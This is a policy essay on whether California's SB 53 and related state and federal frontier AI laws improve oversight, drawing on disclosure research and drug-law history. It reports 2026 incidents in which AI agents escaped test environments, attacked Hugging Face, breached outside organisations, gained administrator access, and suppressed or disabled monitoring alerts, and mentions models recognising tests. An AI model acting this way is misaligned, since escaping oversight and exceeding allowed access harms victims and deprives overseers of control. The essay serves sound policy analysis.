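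### If the measure becomes obsolete

A last objection is that officials may learn the wrong skill, since knowing how to count operations will be of little use if compute stops indicating which models are dangerous. This would be a good argument against an office that did nothing else, but the European requests of August suggest that officials are learning more than that. The first set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and officials who learn to judge the answers can use that skill however a company comes to their attention.

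Experience with tests may become outdated faster. If a new model recognises tests that an evaluator spent two years building, the evaluator will have to start again on some of them. The people who built the old tests are still likely to notice the problem sooner than officials who have only read summaries, which is another reason to pay for technical staff as well as a portal. Toner and Fist would also let the regulator update its criteria regularly, so the staff can act on what they learn.

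California's expertise could suffer more from a loss of filings. Under SB 53, a developer can meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with a designated federal rule that is at least as strict. That rule does not have to require any reports to California, according to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the federal government adopted such a rule and developers chose to follow it, incident reports could go to federal officials instead, and Cal OES staff would have much less to learn from.

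## Do they force out information that would otherwise stay private?

Developers know far more about their models than any official does, and Cal OES can learn only from the information it receives. Defenders of imperfect rules say that disclosure duties narrow this gap. In its first year, SB 53 mostly required the leading companies to publish what they already published. The new information it required went to the state in confidence, and the worst incidents of 2026 became public in other ways.

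### Why developers know more than outsiders

A developer watches its model through months of training and testing, keeps the logs, and often works with versions that have no safeguards. Everyone else sees only the finished product and whatever the developer chooses to write about it. According to Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025), the AI research community was fairly open for decades but has become much more secretive since 2020. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters reported that a Stanford group had studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly carried out incident reports. The companies' average transparency score had fallen over the previous year.

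Economists have a standard argument that firms will reveal their quality even if no law makes them. Suppose five developers have models that cause 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 serious failures per million uses, and customers know this range but not which developer is which. Customers assume that a silent developer is average, with 3 failures. The developers with 1 and 2 therefore gain by publishing their figures. The remaining three now average 4, so the developer with 3 publishes as well, and then the one with 4. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can infer that its figure is 5.

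For this to work, customers must know that a developer has a figure, be able to check it, and care about it. Frontier AI meets all three conditions poorly. When a developer publishes no result, outsiders cannot tell whether a test went badly or was never run. Published scores can also mislead. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark and released a different one. The people at risk are often not customers. Hugging Face had not bought the experimental OpenAI models that attacked it in July 2026, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier.

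Legislators therefore face what the Carnegie report (Ziosi et al.) calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. Waiting may not get them that proof, because the companies hold much of it. SB 53 was meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence now, while leaving most safety decisions to them until legislators know more. Hiscott calls such rules process regulations and compares them to nutrition labels, which are much less burdensome than a ban on an ingredient.

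The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the law. It argued that developers would have to spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). By November 2026, the Carnegie writers could point to models that had exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, so some of the risks were no longer hypothetical. The complaint about time and money is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on whether anybody learns something new from the paperwork.

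### Who learns what

SB 53 uses four channels, and only one of them leads directly to the public.

| Channel | Who provides the information | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Large developers publish both; other frontier developers publish a basic report | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers, normally every three months | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
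| Critical incident reports | All frontier developers | Cal OES; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 |
| Protected whistleblowing | Employees who work on the most serious risks | Managers, the attorney general or federal authorities |

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that California makes companies post their safety documents publicly, whereas European providers submit theirs privately to regulators. Companies may still redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

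An incident report can be very short. The statute, in the text on Counsel Stack, requires the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, says public-records law does not apply to these reports. Confidentiality can be useful because a report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a company may write more frankly to an official than to the press. But it also keeps outside researchers from checking the reports. The annual totals may not help them much, because so few companies train frontier models that Cal OES will have to leave out a good deal to keep anyone from guessing which company it is describing.

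Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps, but the law protects few of them. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors, outside auditors and most other staff (Luskin 2025, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). An engineer who maintains the training computers and sees agents leaving their test environment would probably not qualify. The penalty for violating these protections is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The institute adds that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after a tip, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless somebody has broken the law.

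### What SB 53 added in its first year

Most of what the public received in 2026 was familiar, because leading developers had for years published safety policies and system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. Davis Wright Tremaine advised that developers who already disclosed the required information in system cards would comply with the transparency duty. Brookings concludes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

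The legal duty to publish may still have been useful, because a company can end a voluntary practice whenever it likes. The average transparency score was falling before the law took effect, and a legal minimum matters most for a company that would otherwise have published less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because it holds developers to their safety commitments. But nobody can observe what companies would have published in 2026 without the law, so it is hard to say how much the law helped.

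The clearest addition is the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. Companies use their newest models before the public can, and outsiders otherwise hear little about this period. If OpenAI kept to the default schedule, Cal OES should have received one or two of its summaries by the time agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face. The public cannot find out whether any summary included a warning about such models or was bland. Because only a few officials may read the summaries, they do little to help outside experts challenge a company's reasoning.

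The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step", but its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 expert report that shaped the law. The work it lists as unfinished therefore deserves more weight than its praise. The report says California must still ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it leaves open how detailed safety frameworks must be.

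Enforcement has revealed little so far, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group observed that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An early accusation did come from outside government, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The Midas Project could make the accusation because the framework was public, but OpenAI had published it long before the law required it to.

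### How the incidents of 2026 became known

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, from July 11 to 13. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. The announcement came on July 16. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that the agents were probably responsible. It announced the incident the next day, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first facts therefore came from the victim's security team, and OpenAI then disclosed its own role voluntarily.

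SB 53 played no part in this, because the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control over a model only if someone is injured or killed, which is rare in a break-in at a software company. In the expert report that preceded the law, Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a system for reporting adverse events. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to report all incidents, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*.

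A lower threshold would not have brought the news out faster in this case. OpenAI went public on July 21. Counting from July 20, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, and New York's 72-hour deadline, had its law been in force, on July 23. A confidential report with a short, plain statement would also have revealed much less than the company eventually let outsiders see. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

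However, this is an easy test of voluntary disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Companies have been slower to disclose when no victim comes forward. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed further breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when an incident's significance was uncertain.

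Anthropic's disclosure is the best example of a company apparently coming forward on its own. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, it said that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Some of these dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Up to four months may therefore have passed between the first breach and the announcement, but these dates do not show when Anthropic found out. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face affair prompted the company to search its records or publish what it found. SB 53 probably did not require a report either, unless somebody was hurt.

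A legal investigation produced the most striking number. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems.

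Legal compulsion therefore revealed a fact that voluntary disclosure had not. But the attorney general used general powers that do not depend on a compute threshold or a safety test. California brought the case under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Even the subpoenas had limits. The state says OpenAI answered them with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

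One further disclosure may have fallen within SB 53. According to the Associated Press's account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may count as deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring, the only kind of reportable incident that requires no injury, though it is debatable whether the case meets all the law's conditions. The public would not know whether OpenAI filed a report, even if the law required one.

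Reporting laws also depend on what the company has noticed. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped their test environment. A duty to report within 15 days, or even one hour, doesn't help if the company isn't monitoring its agents, so the law would have to require monitoring as well. OpenAI itself called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

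### What disclosure did in other fields

American factories, restaurants and hospitals have had to publish information about themselves for decades, and economists have measured the effects. The published figures improved in each case, but whether people were safer is much less certain.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories had to report how much of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the figures. The law set no limit on releases. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton studied the share prices of 436 companies around the first publication in June 1989. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out, so investors had evidently learned something new from them. Over roughly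 the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by about 45 per cent.

Factories produced these figures themselves, often from estimates. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006). The monitors did not always show falls as large as companies reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid had suspicious patterns of digits. The inventory also counted pounds, a crude proxy for danger, so a factory could lower its total by switching to a smaller amount of a more toxic chemical.

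Los Angeles County had long inspected its restaurants, but in 1998 it introduced letter grades for them to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared cities within the county that made display compulsory at different times, and compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those elsewhere in California. Inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 per cent.

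The result on illness became a standard argument for disclosure, but it has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). A huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other Southern California counties showed the same apparent improvement without changing their grading. The grades did change scores and customers' choices, but there is no longer good evidence that they prevented much illness.

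Hospital report cards gave the worst result. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart-bypass patients for each hospital and surgeon. New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared the two states with the rest of the country before and after the report cards. They used national records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly heart patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme.

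Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere because surgeons had shifted towards easier cases. The patients' hospital spending in the year before the operation, a sign of how ill they had been, fell by roughly 4 to 5 per cent. The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but overall costs rose and sicker heart patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had a heart attack, not just those who had surgery, so their data included the patients surgeons had turned away, whom the official death rate left out.

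Surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away high-risk patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2 per cent risk of death and 20 with a 10 per cent risk. On average, 3.6 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk patients, 2.6 of the remaining 90 die on average, which is 2.9 per cent. The death rate has fallen by about a fifth, although no operation has become safer. States adjust for patients' known risks to prevent this, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment leaves out.

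### When a better score means better conduct

Disclosure is most likely to improve conduct when an outsider takes the measurement and the company cannot easily change what goes into it. A restaurant can prepare for an inspection, but it cannot choose its inspector or exclude its kitchen. Surgeons, by contrast, could choose their patients, and factories calculated their own emissions. Frontier developers are more like the surgeons and factories, because they choose and run most of their tests and write up the results.

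If a law made developers publish a pass rate on dangerous requests, a developer could raise its rate by choosing easier requests or by training the model on similar ones. SB 53 avoids much of this problem because it requires descriptions and summaries rather than a common score. But this means readers cannot easily compare companies, and customers and investors have less to react to. Share prices in Hamilton's study fell because every factory had to report its releases in the same unit, pounds.

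Incident counts would create a different problem, because a company that monitors more of its runs will find more incidents. Imagine two companies whose agents escape control equally often. One monitors all of its test runs and records 80 escapes, and the other monitors a tenth of its runs and records 8. If only the counts were published, the second company would look ten times safer. OpenAI's count of more than 80 may partly reflect how hard it looked after July, and no other developer has published a comparable figure. A useful rule would require companies to report how many runs they monitored, and how closely, along with the number of incidents, so that they couldn't improve their record by monitoring less.

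Somebody must also be able to use the information. Diners can avoid a restaurant with a C in the window, but few people can judge whether the safeguards in a frontier safety framework are adequate, and somebody whose hospital might suffer a cyberattack cannot opt out of the risk. Public filings therefore work mainly through a small number of specialists, including journalists, rival companies, insurers and officials. This makes keeping filings confidential less of a loss than keeping restaurant grades confidential would be, provided the officials who read the filings can judge them and act.

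### Do penalties for false statements reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalises large developers for broken promises as well as for false statements. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can almost never break that promise, unlike one that promises to test every model for a named danger before its staff use it. Critics can therefore fairly object that the law punishes the developers who commit themselves most clearly. Brookings asks whether transparency reports will drift towards boilerplate.

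The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits the objection. OpenAI treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring certain safeguards for any such model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous, which helped its defence. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from its SB 53 document, as a cautious lawyer would recommend under any law that makes promises binding.

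The fine is too small to explain much vagueness. If a precise promise has a 10 per cent chance of being broken in a year, and the attorney general would discover half of breaches, the expected penalty is at most $50,000 per promise, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Investigations, bad publicity and private lawsuits probably worry developers more. The statute also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake should not lead to a penalty.

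Developers would have an incentive to say little even without SB 53. California's case against OpenAI relies on a general ban on deceptive business practices and quotes the company's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. A developer could have avoided that risk by saying nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to write something on each of ten topics, so a reader can at least notice when a section is empty. The law therefore discourages silence much more than it discourages vagueness.

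Legislators could reduce the problem by asking for more facts and fewer promises. They could require a developer to report the counts of trials and failures that Kaur proposes, and also the share of its agents' activity it monitored and the dates on which it discovered each loss of control and told the people affected. These answers are either true or false, so a penalty for false statements would push companies towards accuracy. Companies could still choose flattering tests, as surgeons chose healthier patients, unless the state specified some of the tests or sent somebody to check. An annual audit like the one in Illinois will not help much if the framework is vague, because an auditor can easily find that a company has substantially complied with undemanding promises.

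## Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Defenders of imperfect rules expect a ratchet, in which a weak first rule makes later, stronger rules easier to enact and hard to reverse. They see additions like Illinois's audit requirement, which California lacks, as progress, though the audit may be easy to pass. American legislators have copied one another's definitions, and the latest federal proposal goes well beyond California's SB 53. But governments have also weakened or postponed several AI rules before companies had to follow them. Public concern grew over the same period, which could explain much of the strengthening without a ratchet.

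### How one law can help or hinder the next

A first law leaves behind definitions and agencies that later legislators can use. The 10^26 operations threshold went from Biden's order into the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also appeared in HB 286, a Utah Republican's bill that failed in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The drafters did not have to work out for themselves which models to cover. A state that already collects incident reports can add a question to the form much more easily than it can set up a new office.

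A rule gives some people an interest in keeping it. Illinois's audits will bring paid work to auditing firms, and a company that already publishes a framework would like its rivals to have to do the same. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, Mondaq reports, and released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws on the day the state House passed the bill. But such supporters may prefer the current rule to a stronger one. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, and auditors paid by developers would have little reason to support him.

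Complying with one rule also makes later rules cheaper to comply with. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends $5 million a year on a safety framework and its records, and that an audit of those records costs $1 million. If a legislature required both at once, the developer would face $6 million in new costs. If the developer already had the framework, requiring the audit would add only $1 million, so the developer would have less reason to fight it.

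After a few years of mandatory reports, voters and legislators may also come to see oversight of AI developers as normal, so a stricter rule would seem a smaller step.

But the first law can also make a stronger one harder to pass. Legislators have limited time, and after a long fight over one AI bill many will not want another. Opponents can point out that the state already has an AI safety law, and voters who don't know what it contains may believe it has solved the problem. Congress can also pass a weak national rule that preempts stricter state laws, which can prevent states from requiring more than the national rule does.

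### From a presidential order to state audits

| Date | Step | Gained | Lost or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | The 10^26 threshold; reports to the federal government | A statute that would outlast the president |
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | An expert report on what to do instead | Annual audits; reports of all incidents |
| January 2025 | Revocation of the order | Nothing | Federal reporting |
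| September 2025 | SB 53 | Binding duties on frameworks and incident reports | Audits; minimum standards for frameworks |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office | The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; much larger fines |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits; protection for contractors who report dangers | Minimum standards for frameworks |
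| July 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act, introduced but not passed | Minimum standards; emergency orders | The states' power to add duties |

The strongest proposals came before SB 53, although state rules appear to have tightened since then. Each new state law or bill in the table contains something that California's law lacks. SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which does not require them. Illinois brought audits back in 2026, but state laws have recovered only part of what legislators had already voted for.

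New York's case is worse for the theory. In June 2025, before any state had a frontier AI law in force, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. By the time the governor signed the final version, California had passed the milder SB 53, and the rewritten act shares most of that law's wording. An existing law saves legislators work by giving them definitions to reuse, but it also gives them a compromise to copy. Nobody can tell whether the governor would have accepted the stronger bill if California had passed nothing.

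Federal politicians have also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

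### What the FRONTIER Act would add and remove

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad federal AI law called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adopted many safety provisions from the state laws. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk became H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23.

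The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and goes beyond the state laws in several ways. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, so a developer could no longer satisfy the law with an empty promise. Loss of control over a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the law would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California.

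The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". These organisations would check whether a company followed its framework, as Illinois's auditors do, but would also judge whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use for 45 days, then issue a 90-day order and renew it based on new findings.

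In exchange, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so it appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new." States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and keep their general laws, including the unfair competition and nuisance laws California has used against OpenAI. The whistleblower protections in the targeted laws would apparently survive, because they fall outside the three areas.

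Section 9 also covers more companies than the rest of the bill. The federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state duties protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model. The bill would not require incident reports from the developer of a small but dangerous model, and states could not require them either.

The bill makes this gap hard to close, because the under secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it as training becomes more efficient. If the threshold stayed the same, it would cover more models each year. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The under secretary could reverse that growth in coverage by raising the threshold through regulation.

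*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on December 1, Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's HB 286, criticised the federal proposal for blocking state law for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. But the three-year limit comes from the June draft, and Section 9 of the introduced bill has no expiry date.

The sponsors may still fix the problem. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would change Section 9 to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The revised bill would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Ten days after the outline was published, no outsiders had seen the bill's full text.

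A floor requires a way to decide whether one law is more protective than another. Suppose federal law required companies to report any loss of control within 15 days, and a state required a report within 72 hours but only if somebody was hurt. The state's rule would be faster but cover fewer incidents, so a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress and may ask for more.

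### Can a weak rule be as bad as none?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made the best-known case against weak regulation during the fight over the ten-year moratorium. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had opposed the moratorium in the New York Times and called for a national transparency standard. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, replied that a federal law could require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. Companies would get credit for accepting regulation and carry on much as before. They argued that such a law would be "as harmful as no regulation itself".

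This argument is strongest when the federal rule sets a ceiling. The three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country. If strictness were scored from 0 to 10, with California at 4, New York at 5, Illinois at 6 and every other state at 0, a national developer would have to meet a standard of 6. A federal ceiling of 3 would lower that to 3 everywhere, although 47 states would gain a law they never had. A federal floor of 3 would leave it at 6. A ceiling of 8 would raise the standard today, but no state could go to 9 later.

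Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI similarly calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The bill introduced in July would displace less. Whether it would be better than the state laws depends mostly on how quickly states would otherwise have improved them.

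Americans for Responsible Innovation supports SB 53 as a state law but opposes copying it into a federal one, because Congress is slower to update laws. The group points out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily revise SB 53, whereas a federal update can take years even when everyone agrees on it. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Part of AI Now's argument does not depend on preemption. Brennan and colleagues cite Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support when many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology. The law instead provided for optional audits and consultation. It may have displaced a ban by giving legislators something else to vote for. However, this counts against the law only if a ban could have passed, and nobody knows whether it could.

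The objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to a state disclosure law like SB 53, which cannot stop another state or Congress from going further. Brennan and colleagues themselves call disclosure requirements necessary and urgent. The danger is that Congress copies a weak state law into a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules. The reusable definitions that are supposed to lead to stronger rules would then help to prevent them. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in the negotiations over Illinois's law, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has described the strategy as "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws establish a national standard before Congress acts.

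### Ratchet or rising concern?

If the ratchet works, rules should be hard to reverse. But on May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's broad 2024 law on AI discrimination, based largely on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, which are 16 and 12 months later than the original dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same European law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it tightened some rules while delaying others.

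Colorado, the EU and New York all changed their rules before companies had to comply with them. This fits the compliance-cost mechanism, because a company that has not yet spent anything on compliance still has every reason to resist. The EU kept to its schedule for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which had already applied for a year. SB 53 has not been weakened in its first year in force. Biden's order is a partial exception, because companies had begun reporting under it, but a president could revoke it alone. A statute seems to become harder to reverse once it takes effect, although a few cases from a couple of years are weak evidence.

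Whether early rules cause later ones is harder to establish, since something else may cause both. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll from the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, though some were presumably thinking of electricity bills. Voters like these would push legislators towards stricter rules even if no weak rule had come first.

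Incidents have the same effect. The L.A. Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the week news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot explain the whole bill, because the June draft already required outside audits. But that draft came after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and Bullock says Washington's attitude changed markedly with that announcement.

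The shared wording shows that state laws shaped the federal bill, but it does not show that Congress would have done less without them. To test that, a researcher would compare how places with and without an earlier weak law responded to the same incident. Suppose 6 of 10 states with a disclosure law pass a stricter one after an incident, and only 3 of 10 other states pass anything comparable. The weak laws may have led to the stricter ones, or voters in the first group may have been more worried from the start. A better test would compare states where a weak bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed. Nobody can do this yet, because there are only three state laws and two of them have not taken effect.

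The little evidence that exists suggests that states copy each other more than they strengthen their own laws. Illinois had no frontier law before it adopted the strictest one. Utah has none, yet Fiefia won his June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to bring his bill back. California comes closest to strengthening its own law, because its officials reviewed SB 53 within a year of its taking effect and recommended changes, although they did so after the summer's hackings.

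### Three American drug laws

American drug law has a longer record. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines and made manufacturers disclose certain ingredients, such as opium and alcohol. Companies did not have to show that their medicines were safe or effective. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not prohibit false claims of a cure. In response, Congress banned fraudulent claims a year later, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive, which was difficult.

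By 1933 officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were campaigning for a new law, using an exhibition of harmful products that the existing one allowed. Their bill stalled in Congress for five years. In autumn 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture's safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. It required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, a requirement added to the legislation only after the deaths.

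The weak 1906 law still helped a good deal. It had given the government the chemists and inspectors who tracked the poison across the country and recovered most of it. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), Carol Ballentine's history of the episode, explains that they could seize the product only because it was mislabeled. The company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to act. The old law therefore provided an agency that could limit the damage and show Congress what the law lacked, but the agency had failed to win a stronger law on its own.

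The 1938 Act was fairly weak, because a drug could go on sale automatically after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which kept the drug off the American market. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Public alarm in 1962 revived a stalled drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver. The resulting law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

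Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was dangerous, so the disaster does not explain why Congress demanded proof of effectiveness. Reformers had prepared that requirement beforehand. *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, shows that the agency's reviewers were already weighing effectiveness in the 1950s, under a law that covered only safety. The disaster secured the votes for a bill that the agency and the senator had largely shaped.

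West Germany provides a rough comparison. Thalidomide did far more harm there, but the country had no agency like the FDA, and it did not require full proof of safety and effectiveness before approval until a law of 1976. This suggests that an existing regulator helps a country respond quickly to a disaster, though the two countries differed in many other ways. Even in the United States, it took 32 years to strengthen the original drug law and another 24 to strengthen it again, each time in response to a disaster. This history offers little comfort to anyone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous within a decade.

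### Experiments on small first steps

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of the ratchet since the 1960s. In the "foot-in-the-door" technique, an experimenter makes a small request before a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About 17 per cent of those who received only this request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. The usual explanation is that people who have agreed once begin to see themselves as people who help.

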